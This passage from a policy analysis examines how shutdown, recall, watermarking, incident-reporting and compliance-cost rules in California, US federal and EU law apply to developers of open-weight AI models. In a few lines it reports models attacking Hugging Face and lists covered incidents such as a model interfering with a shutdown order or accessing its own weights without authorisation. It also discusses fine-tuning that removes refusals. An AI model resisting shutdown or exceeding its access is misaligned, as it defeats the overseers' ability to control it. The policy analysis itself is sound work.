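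Wiener amended the bill several times. The tracked changes on LegiPlex, a site that follows legislation, show that amendments replaced "exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" and made "full shutdown" a defined term. In the final version, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and any copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the duty as covering models that companies "directly control". The duty therefore did not cover downloaded copies, so the switch would not have threatened Li's programmers.

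The duties about derivatives were harder to fix. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model had no obligations under the final bill, so the original developer still had to consider what nearly all modifiers might do. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a catastrophe, and could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Developers could meet this duty because it required sensible precautions before release but no control afterwards. For a dangerous enough model, though, reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights closed.

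SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to know who their customers were and to be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model, according to a 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such checks could catch someone training a new model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, but they would miss most people who modify a finished model, because fine-tuning takes so little computing power.

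Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill chose models by their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems were developing.

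*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, counters that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The veto is poor evidence that rules for open models cannot work, because Newsom mentioned neither open-source software nor the shutdown duty, and the amendments had already removed the most obviously impossible rule.

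### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the idea of a shutdown duty in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Their bill would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or stop their most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

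The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.

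The bill covers a company only if it runs the system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. The bill would not cover a developer that only published weights, however capable its model. It could cover a cloud company that earned enough from hosting that same model, and that company could comply by turning off its own service.

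The bill is harder to apply to a company that both sells access to a model and publishes its weights, because it does not specify whether shutting down "such technology" means shutting down the company's service or every copy of the model. The first reading is more natural, since the bill refers to ending users' access and checking compliance through telemetry, the usage data that a hosted system sends back to its operator. But the department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, considering, among other factors, how developers make the weights available. A future rule could therefore bring publishers of open weights into the scheme or exclude them more clearly.

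A company could owe up to $2 million for each day of a violation and up to $20 million for each day it failed to carry out an emergency order. If an emergency order covered downloaded copies, the maximum penalty would reach $600 million after 30 days, and the company could do nothing to stop it from rising. The department would have to consider good-faith efforts when setting the amount, but few boards would rely on that when deciding whether to approve a release.

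The narrower reading has a drawback too. If only hosted copies need an off switch, a developer can avoid the duty by publishing a model and letting others run it. The public would then have no guaranteed way to stop an open model, even if it were as capable as a closed model that must have an off switch. Some of the bill's categories also make little sense for open weights. One kind of incident is a model gaining access to its own weights without authorisation, but a model can freely download its own weights once a developer has published them.

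### Revoking the licence of an unknown user

California enacted a duty of this kind in the *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024). The Act required providers of systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, so that software could identify their origin. If a provider licensed its system to someone else, the contract had to require the licensee to keep the marking function. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled it, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

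Revoking licences to enforce the marking of AI content works for a company with a few hundred business customers, each of which has signed a contract and can lose its access. A developer of open weights typically attaches the same public licence to every download and never learns who accepted it. Some common open licences, including Apache 2.0, are irrevocable as long as the user follows their terms, which don't cover marking AI content. Even if the developer could revoke the licence, the user's copy of the model would keep working, and the state would have to find the user and sue.

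The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000, which became law on 30 September, replaced its revocation duty. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new rules. A provider must tell licensees about the Act's requirements when it grants a licence. After that, it has to act only if it knows that an "identifiable" licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the rules. It then has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither or sends no report, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General.

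Under the enacted text on CalMatters (2026), providers also need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. An open developer can comply with this version because it doesn't have to look for violations among thousands of downloaders it doesn't know. It can put the notice about the Act's requirements in the licence that comes with the download. If a newspaper reports that a named company has stripped the marks from the developer's image model, the developer can email that company.

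The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, explains that the bill's drafters changed the rule to make it compatible with common licensing practices. The technology industry group TechNet still complained that the draft left model developers to police their customers. SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, which extended the rule to small developers. So the legislature made the duty possible for open developers to meet while applying it to many more of them.

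From 1 January 2027, another California rule will prohibit sites that host model weights for download from knowingly offering a generative system that fails to place the required marks. Hugging Face and Civitai can comply with this rule because they can remove files from their own sites. The rule could still affect many image models that people shared without any marking function, and users who have already downloaded one can keep using it.

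### Marks that users can remove

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty applies to providers of systems, so the Lisbon company would not take it on just by publishing Tejo's weights. A firm that built Tejo into a writing app would have the duty, and its ability to comply would depend partly on what the weights could do.

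A developer can mark a model's images in two ways. Ordinary software can add a hidden pattern after the model makes an image, but anyone running the model at home can skip that step, just as they can skip Stable Diffusion's safety filter. The developer can also train the model to include the pattern in everything it generates. Removing the pattern then takes further training, but one person can do this and share the retrained model.

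The European Commission supported a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft called for open-weight models to have marks encoded in the weights during training, so that companies building on them could comply more easily. The aim was sensible, because most such companies have no reason to remove the marks. The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, it requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector that smaller companies can join. A small open developer could use such a detector instead of running its own.

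Marks are also unreliable on images from closed models. The Californian committee notes that screenshots, file compression and programs such as Photoshop can strip marks fairly easily, whichever model made the image. Someone can also pass a genuine photograph through a generator to give it a false mark. But a closed service can at least mark nearly everything it produces, while someone with a modified open model can produce large numbers of images that never had a mark.

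The phrase "technically feasible", which also appears in SB 1000, is ambiguous for open models. A mark that is very hard to remove may be feasible if the developer keeps the model closed but not if it publishes the weights. If regulators judge feasibility given the developer's choice of release, open developers will have weaker obligations than closed ones. If they judge it by what any developer of that model could have achieved, the phrase gives open developers no protection. Neither law settles which reading applies, and the answer could decide whether some image models are lawful to publish.

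### Mitigation and recall under the AI Act

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks, but does not specify which measures to use. In principle, a closed developer that relies on account bans and an open one that relies on filtered training data could both comply.

Under the Commission's voluntary code for these duties, published in July 2025, what a developer is expected to do depends partly on how it releases its model. Its safeguards should be robust enough, given the release strategy, to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring requests and holding back the weights at first. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the developer publishes them. For monitoring after release, the code suggests methods such as watching public forums and software repositories,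 which a developer can do equally well when the weights are open.

Providers who sign the code commit to releasing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If those risks would be acceptable only with account checks and monitoring, the developer may sell access to the model but not publish its weights. This effectively bans open release of that model. Unlike a general shutdown duty, however, the restriction follows from an assessment of what the model can do, and a weaker open model would pass.

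Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider of open weights can mostly achieve withdrawal by deleting its files and asking hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot achieve recall, which means getting back or disabling copies that people already have. For AI systems, the Act defines recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" this, which suggests a serious attempt could be enough. The definition does not mention models, so the provider cannot be sure that the same reasoning applies.

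Suppose the company publishes Tejo 2 in January, testers find in March that it can help people attack water systems, and the Commission asks for a recall. The company could take down the files, warn the firms it knows are using the model and release a safer version. An honest water company would probably switch. An attacker would keep the January version, and thousands of other people would still have copies to share.

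The Commission can fine a provider for failing to carry out such a request only if the failure was intentional or negligent. It would be odd to call the company negligent in March for not doing the impossible, but the Commission might argue that the company was negligent in January, when it published a model with systemic risk that it knew it could never recall. No court has ruled on that argument. If it succeeded, every open release of such a model would expose the developer to the risk of a fine, even if the developer had tested the model carefully.

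### What each duty could require instead

A provider of open weights could meet a modified version of each of these duties. Some versions give up much of the protection, others very little.

| Duty | Legal example | What it assumes | What fails after download | A version that open providers could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a model | First version of SB 1047 | The provider can stop every copy | Other people's copies keep running | Be able to shut down the copies it hosts |
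| Recalling or correcting it | AI Act, Article 93 | Users return or update their copies | Users can keep and share the old version | Remove the files, warn known users and publish a correction |
| Monitoring use | AI Kill Switch Act, suspension of risky patterns of use | Requests pass through the provider's computers | The provider sees no requests | Monitor hosted use and look into outside reports |
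| Checking users' identity | SB 1047, rules for computing clusters | Users must rent a lot of computing power | Small fine-tuning jobs and home computers escape | Check customers of hosted services and very large rentals |
| Reporting incidents | AI Act, Article 55 | The provider hears of incidents | It learns only what others tell it | Report known incidents and give the public a way to report more |
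| Marking outputs | AI Act, Article 50 | The marking function stays in place | Users can delete it or train it away | Release the model with marking switched on and offer a detector |
| Keeping refusals in place | First version of SB 1047, allowance for later changes | Modifiers cannot undo the safety training | Fine-tuning removes the refusals | Test the model before release with its refusals removed |

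Open release weakens incident reporting less than it weakens the other safeguards. The 15-day limit in the kill switch bill starts only when a company learns of an incident, so a provider that never learns of one has not broken the rule. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that Moran had also introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June. The provider of an open model may still hear of very few incidents, so officials would learn of more if the law also required hosts and deployers to report.

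Open release weakens monitoring much more. Anthropic was able to find and ban hackers who used Claude, but it could not have done so if they had run the model on their own computers. The loss is smaller for a very large model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because most users have to rent computers to run it, and a dedicated host could watch for attacks.

### Whether an impossible duty is a bad duty

Opponents of these duties argue that a rule nobody can follow while publishing weights bans open release without legislators having knowingly voted for a ban. A legislature that openly proposed to prohibit open release would have to explain which models it meant and what the public would lose. A legislature that merely requires an off switch may never hold that debate, or even notice that it is needed. California's experience supports this argument. Legislators there narrowed both the shutdown and revocation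 duties after hearing how open licensing works, so they apparently had not intended to stop open release. However, the objection is about how lawmakers should decide, and an openly enacted ban would answer it completely.

Supporters reply that a product that cannot be made safe should not be sold. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of the kill switch bill, "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch." Nobody would excuse a carmaker for leaving out the brakes because its design had no room for them. A developer can also comply with any shutdown duty by keeping the weights closed. The duty becomes impossible to meet only if the developer chooses to publish them, and it knows beforehand that publishing will have this effect.

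That reply shows that an impossible duty can be fair, but not that it is worth imposing. We require brakes because cars without them would kill a great many people and nothing else would prevent those deaths. We don't require publishers to be able to recall every copy of a chemistry textbook, although a few readers may misuse it. To tell whether a model is more like the car or the textbook, a legislature has to know how much harm continuing control would prevent, and whether some other duty would prevent most of it.

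A hypothetical example shows why the second comparison matters. Suppose that publishing a model would cause $100 million of expected harm a year and bring $50 million of benefits that a closed version would not. A shutdown duty that kept the model closed would cut the harm to $20 million. Compared with doing nothing, it would prevent $80 million of harm and lose $50 million of benefits, for a net gain of $30 million. Now suppose that filtering the training data and testing the model before release would cut the harm to $40 million, cost $5 million a year and leave the model open. This would produce a larger net gain of $55 million.

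Now suppose that the model could help someone start a pandemic, so that the expected harm is $10 billion a year. Keeping the model closed would cut this to $1 billion, while filtering and testing would cut it only to $8 billion. Closing the model would then prevent $7 billion more harm a year, which far outweighs the $50 million of lost benefits. In this case, the fact that no one can shut down downloaded copies would be a reason to prevent the release, because no substitute for that control would reduce the harm nearly as much.

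By this test, providers' inability to make marks on generated images permanent is a poor reason to prevent open release. People can strip marks from a closed model's images too, and laws against sharing intimate images without consent apply whether or not an image is marked. Marking images by default would give honest users most of the benefit. Licence revocation is an even weaker reason, because people who intend to misuse a model are the least likely to stop when told their licence has been revoked.

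The law could require whoever operates an AI agent to keep a working off switch. For open models, this would achieve much of what a shutdown duty on the original developer would, without involving the developer, because operators usually want to stop an agent that goes wrong by accident. It would not stop an operator who wants the agent to cause harm. The useful safeguard against such operators has to come before the weights are published, when the developer can remove the model's refusals itself and measure what an attacker would gain, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

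If those tests show that a model would give an attacker substantial help in causing mass deaths, none of the achievable duties in the table would be enough. A legislature that wants to stop such a release should ban developers from publishing models with that ability and specify what evidence would prove that a model has it. A shutdown duty for all copies would also stop the release, but it would block harmless models above the same size or cost threshold too, even if their developers showed that they were safe.

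## Safeguards that make open release commercially unattractive

A company that publishes weights can test the model beforehand, write documentation and hire an auditor, but these duties cost money, and most people who download a model pay its developer nothing. If the duties cost a developer more than the release is worth to it, the developer will probably keep the model closed or not release it at all.

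### How developers earn money from free weights

Many developers sell online access to the models they publish, as Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines Lab do. But anyone else can host the same weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven other companies that offered access to the model on the day of release. These companies hadn't paid to train the model, so they could charge less than a developer that had to recover that cost.

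Other developers give a model away to help sell something else. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, Alibaba rents out cloud computing, and smaller firms sell support or help businesses with fine-tuning. A developer can also publish its small models and charge for the largest. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Alibaba plans to do this with its Qwen4 models. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay or ask permission. Releases that bring in no money directly may still help a company recruit engineers and find customers, or help a university group win its next grant.

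A closed provider can pay for a new safety duty by raising its prices slightly. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. A closed provider that sold 10 trillion output tokens a year at that price would take in $45 million, and could cover a duty that cost $3 million by charging an extra 30 cents per million tokens. If the weights were open and other hosts sold nine-tenths of those tokens, the developer would have to add $3 per million instead, and its customers could move to a host that still charged $4.50.

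A company that could either publish a model or sell access to it will publish if:

Value of opening − cost of opening > value of staying closed − cost of staying closed

A duty that costs this company the same whether it releases the weights or keeps them closed doesn't push it towards closing. Only the extra costs of opening do that, such as the cost of testing the model with its refusals removed. But a university group has no service to sell, so its alternative to opening is usually no release, and a duty that is identical for open and closed models can still stop it from publishing.

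### Testing, audits and paperwork

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are up to €400,000 and up to 17 percent on top of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites both and argues that such costs tempt companies to get around the Act while obeying its wording. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a 2021 study and the €400,000 to a 2024 study of certain AI systems. In 2021 the draft Act had no duties specific to general-purpose models. So neither figure is a good guide to the cost of publishing weights.

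The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant, because it examined the duties that the European Parliament wanted for general-purpose models and compared the cost of meeting them with the total investment in a model. As an invented example, suppose the compliance work for one model takes five people three months, at €10,000 per person per month. The total of €150,000 is very little for a company that spends tens of millions on training, but a university group of four people would have to stop its research for almost four months to do the same work. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) describes the Act's requirements as a substantial documentation burden for ordinary researchers. The Act exempts models used only for research before they reach the market, but publication can end that exemption.

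Audits add a recurring cost. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required an independent audit every year. The bill would also have made developers keep each full audit report for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. Published weights can stay available indefinitely, so this duty might never have ended, though storing a report costs almost nothing.

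AEI, an American think tank, calls estimates of AI compliance costs "notoriously unreliable", so it is worth checking how much any conclusion depends on which estimate is used.

### The same bill for three developers

Suppose a law requires €1 million of work before any release, with €150,000 for staff and €850,000 for outside tests and an audit. The table applies this cost to three hypothetical developers and shows who would still pay under each of two possible exemptions, one for developers with less than €500 million in revenue and one for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

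| Developer | Yearly income | Training operations | Bill as a share of income | Pays with the revenue exemption | Pays with the compute exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed provider | €2 billion in usage fees | 10^26 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Company that publishes weights | €20 million from hosting and support | 2 × 10^25 | 5% | No | Yes |
| University group | €3 million grant | 5 × 10^23 | 33% | No | No |

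The bill would barely affect the closed provider. If the open company keeps 8 percent of its income, or €1.6 million, as profit, the bill would take more than 60 percent of that profit. The university group would need a larger grant. If the duty cost only €100,000, the group's share would fall to about 3 percent, and it could probably still publish. The effect of the duty therefore depends as much on the size of the bill as on who has to pay it.

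The revenue exemption saves the open company €1 million, but nobody would then have to test its model, which used a fifth as much training compute as the closed provider's and might be dangerous. The compute exemption avoids this problem. It also helps a rich company that publishes many small models. With only the revenue exemption, such a company would pay €30 million to release thirty of them.

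A low compute threshold exempts very few developers. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Requiring the €1 million package for each would have cost at least €201 million. The duties the EU actually imposes at that level are much lighter.

California's SB 53 bases developers' duties on both company size and compute. The privacy-software company Secure Privacy explains that every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up therefore has only the cheaper duty. In the EU, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment extended existing relief for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat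 larger ones. But the systemic-risk class depends on a model's capability and compute, so being small doesn't exempt a start-up from it.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can cost far more than the tests. Suppose the open company's model would be the best open one for four months, earning €5 million a month, until a rival overtook it on a fixed date. A three-month delay would cut that lead to one month and cost the company €15 million, fifteen times the price of the testing.

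The loss could be much smaller if the rule delayed only the publication of the weights. The company could sell access to the model in the meantime, with no other host undercutting it, and might earn more than by publishing at once. Moonshot and Thinking Machines have both chosen to start this way. A university group can't sell access like this, and its funding may run out before the tests are finished. A company that earns well from exclusive access during the delay might also decide never to publish.

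### Responsibility for what modifiers do

The developer may also have to pay for harm caused by models that other people have changed. If a model had 10,000 derivatives, each with a one-in-100,000 chance per year of leading to a successful claim against the original developer, and each claim cost €5 million, the expected cost would be €500,000 a year. With 170,000 derivatives, the lower of the two counts for Alibaba's Qwen family, it would be €8.5 million. The real chances may be far lower, but the developer's exposure would still grow with the model's popularity, even if its income did not. A closed provider that sells fine-tuning can charge for this risk, inspect the customer's data and make the customer accept responsibility in a contract.

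The EU moves some duties to modifiers who pass its one-third threshold, which for the Lisbon company's Tejo is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. If a modifier doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for a model without systemic risk. A hospital that fine-tuned Tejo with 10^23 operations would be far below the threshold if the company had published its compute figure, but could be above it otherwise. Users can tell from the weights how many parameters Tejo has, but not how many tokens it was trained on. By publishing the compute figure, the company could spare them a legal burden at almost no cost.

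The test applies only to other people's modifications. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never legally creates a new model. The company remains responsible for every later version of Tejo it trains from the same base.

When someone changes a model with systemic risk enough to pass the threshold, the original provider's exposure under the Act falls, because the European Commission accepts that the provider could not reasonably foresee how so large a change would affect the risk. This implies that the provider may have to foresee the effects of smaller changes. The original provider therefore has to consider the removal of refusals in its own risk assessment, and for most derivatives it remains the only party with a model provider's duties.

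The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, so they do not determine who pays damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion should protect volunteers and perhaps many universities, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers cannot rely on it.

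### Uncertainty and insurance

Developers can budget more easily for a predictable compliance cost than for an unpredictable one. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission acknowledged that outside evaluators might use inconsistent methods at first, so a developer could pay for tests and still not know whether they were good enough. Providers that don't sign the voluntary code of practice must show another way that they comply, and may receive more requests for information.

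The EU's maximum fine is also harsher for small companies, because it never falls below €15 million. The maximum is €60 million, or 3 percent of income, for the large closed provider in the table, and €15 million, or 75 percent of income, for the open company. Actual fines would probably be much lower, but a cautious board or lender may plan for the maximum.

Insurance can turn an uncertain loss into a fixed yearly payment if an insurer can price the risk. Suppose an insurer knows only that the yearly chance of a €100 million claim is between 0.1 and 2 percent. The average yearly loss is then between €100,000 and €2 million. A cautious insurer will charge close to the higher figure, even to a careful developer whose actual risk may be lower.

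Published weights also remain in use after an insurance policy expires. A closed provider that loses its insurance can withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model might need cover in 2031 for weights it published in 2026, long after the weights stopped earning money. A law could reduce this problem by capping the developer's liability or ending it after a set number of years, though victims or taxpayers would then bear any further losses.

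### Evidence that rules deter release

Developers have said that regulation would stop them from releasing models openly. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, responded to the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. It accepted that a large developer with a compliance department might be able to meet the duties, but predicted a "chilling effect" on independent developers and researchers. The company had an interest in the outcome, and the draft applied the same duties to every foundation model. The final Act exempts open models without systemic risk from much of the paperwork and does not impose the duties on most people who modify models, so the forecast is weak evidence about the law now in force.

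Licences that exclude Europe are better evidence, because the developer gives up users. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. That September, the Llama 3.2 licence gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the models that could read images, though they could still use products that others had built with those models. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model from the Chinese company Tencent, excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea.

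These cases show that regulation can affect where a developer offers its weights, but not that safety duties were the reason. Axios reported that Meta was concerned about privacy law on training with Europeans' data, not about the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines do now give developers a reason to exclude the EU. If a developer outside Europe clearly rules out use of its model there, and a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties, even though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

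Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, as the marketing-news site PPC Land reported. Yet Meta published Muse Spark Open about ten weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks later. Developers kept releasing large open models after enforcement began, although nobody can count the smaller projects that may have been quietly abandoned.

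### Closures with other causes

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in November 2026. Its announcement did not mention publishing them, and the coverage by Stan and PyTorchKR gives no regulatory reason. Alibaba had published the weights of the previous model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August, but that was its first open Max model, so closing Qwen4-Max was a return to its usual practice. The reason is most likely commercial, since Alibaba can attract developers with its small models and charge for the large one without competing against other companies that host it.

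Dean Ball of OpenAI makes a more general version of this point, arguing that open-weight models discourage investment in the most advanced AI. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, rejects this argument as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Whatever the effect on investment across the industry, a company that has spent heavily on training has an obvious reason to keep its best model closed, even where no safety law applies.

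Meta's decisions had more to do with safety. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the first Muse Spark crossed Meta's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities before the company added safeguards. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Six months after releasing that model, Meta published Muse Spark Open with additional safety training and said it met the company's thresholds. Chen (2026) describes this as a change of direction in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta still kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing both security and performance, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

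In September Meta had not decided whether to publish another model, Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the EU's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category that would probably include such a capable model. This may have made Meta hesitate, but losing the exemption mostly means extra paperwork, and several of Meta's earlier licences would not have qualified for it anyway.

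A developer's decision to withhold model weights is therefore poor evidence of overregulation unless the developer would have released them under lighter rules. For the largest companies, commercial motives and their own safety judgements explain the known cases at least as well as regulation does. Compliance costs are a more plausible deterrent for small companies and universities because they can use up their budgets, but the evidence is mostly predictions and cost estimates.

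### Whether the developer should pay

Supporters of these duties reply that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. In their view, if a release is profitable only because other people bear its harms, society loses nothing when it ends. During the negotiations over the AI Act, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, listed other groups that wanted requirements for these models, from the Ada Lovelace Institute to European creative organisations. Several favoured a tiered approach.

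But open developers also create benefits that nobody pays them for. Chavez's survey of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China found 23 language models built on existing open weights. Meta's Llama was the most common base, used for national models in countries such as Greece, Indonesia and Chile. Suppose a release brings its developer €2 million, gives the public another €30 million of benefits and causes €5 million of expected harm. Society gains €27 million. But if the developer has to pay for the harm and can't charge for the public benefits, it will lose €3 million by publishing, so it won't publish.

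If the expected harm were €500 million, the same charge would rightly stop the release. The reply also works when the developer can reduce the risk cheaply. A €200,000 filter that prevents €4 million of harm is worth requiring even if it makes the release slightly less profitable. The reply works badly when the cost is fixed regardless of risk, as when a student's small model needs the same audit as a model that can break into company networks.

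Someone other than the developer can sometimes control the risk at lower cost. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Hosts of open models collect usage fees, so they can pay for monitoring as closed providers do. But they can't monitor people who run the weights on their own hardware, so a model that might help cause a catastrophe still needs to be tested before release.

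Governments could pay for some of those tests, as the UK and US did when their institutes examined Kimi K3. This would make the most sense for universities and small companies whose models bring large public benefits. The developer would still have to act on the results. If a test showed that a model would substantially help someone start a pandemic, and the developer could not afford better safeguards, that would be a reason not to publish the weights.

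## Legal and practical limits on restricting published weights

If tests show that a model would help someone start a pandemic, a government can order the developer not to publish the weights, but only if it has jurisdiction over the developer. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China. US officials cannot make a Chinese company such as Moonshot AI withhold a model's weights, and once the company has published them, no government can collect all the copies. Any restriction then has to apply to others who store, run or use the model.

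### Who a government can reach

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model and the US government decides a week later that it is too dangerous. The government could send orders to several parties.

| Who receives the order | What it could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Little, unless the company has assets or customers in the United States | Every copy already published |
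| A hosting site such as Hugging Face | An end to downloads from that site | Existing copies, file-sharing networks and sites abroad |
| A company that runs the model for customers | An end to that service | Similar services abroad |
| A cloud company that rents out computers | Refusal of customers known to run the model | Customers who don't reveal what they run |
| A business that uses the model | A switch to another model | Businesses abroad |
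| A person with the weights at home | Punishment, if investigators find out | Almost everyone in this position |

Only an order to the developer before publication could prevent every copy, and in this example only China could enforce one.

In 2025, Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of the most capable models to appoint a representative in the EU, but CEPS notes that this representative has no control over copies of the weights. CEPS wants the EU to place duties on the hosting sites instead, as California will do for image models that lack the required marks.

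Many copies of published weights are already out of regulators' reach. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports a Chinese official's July count of more than 10 billion downloads. There are fewer copies than downloads because one user may download a model many times, but no one could trace every copy.

### Whether a ban stops only lawful users

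MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a mandatory safety assessment. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control use the same argument, yet many countries have banned guns and become safer. He thinks attackers would need to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these. He also thinks a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it.

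MacCarthy's reply works best for very large models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because someone who gets the weights from a file-sharing network still needs powerful computers to run them. A company that offers the model as a service knows what it is running, but one that only rents out computers may not unless it inspects its customers' work, and a hospital or bank would have good reason to object to such inspection. The reply is much weaker for a model that runs on a laptop, or one the developer distributes without a hosting site, as Mistral AI did.

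The comparison with guns is imperfect too, because someone has to manufacture and transport every gun, while one person can copy a file for thousands of others at almost no cost. MacCarthy's other comparison, with child sexual abuse images, is closer. Those images are also files, and removing them from major sites is worthwhile even though it doesn't end the supply. But restricting a capable model may affect millions of lawful users, a problem that doesn't arise with those images.

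Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a million lawful users and a thousand people who want to misuse it. Banning it from the major hosts stops 95 percent of the lawful users and 60 percent of the others. The ban would stop 600 would-be offenders, so Peng would be wrong that it stops only lawful users. But it would also stop 950,000 lawful users, and the 400 offenders who kept the model would probably be the most skilled and determined. Stopping 600 fraudsters would prevent a lot of fraud, but stopping 600 people would be far less reassuring if one of the remaining 400 wanted to start a pandemic. A hosting ban is therefore least reliable against catastrophic harms, which would be the best justification for it.

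The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes such restrictions, asks in *Model Panic* whether limiting access to a provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". Making a capability harder to use can still help. If removing a hacking model from major sites delayed most criminals by two months, software companies would have two more months to repair flaws. That delay would help much less if defenders needed years to prepare.

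### American export controls on weights

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most American controls on technology with both civilian and military uses.

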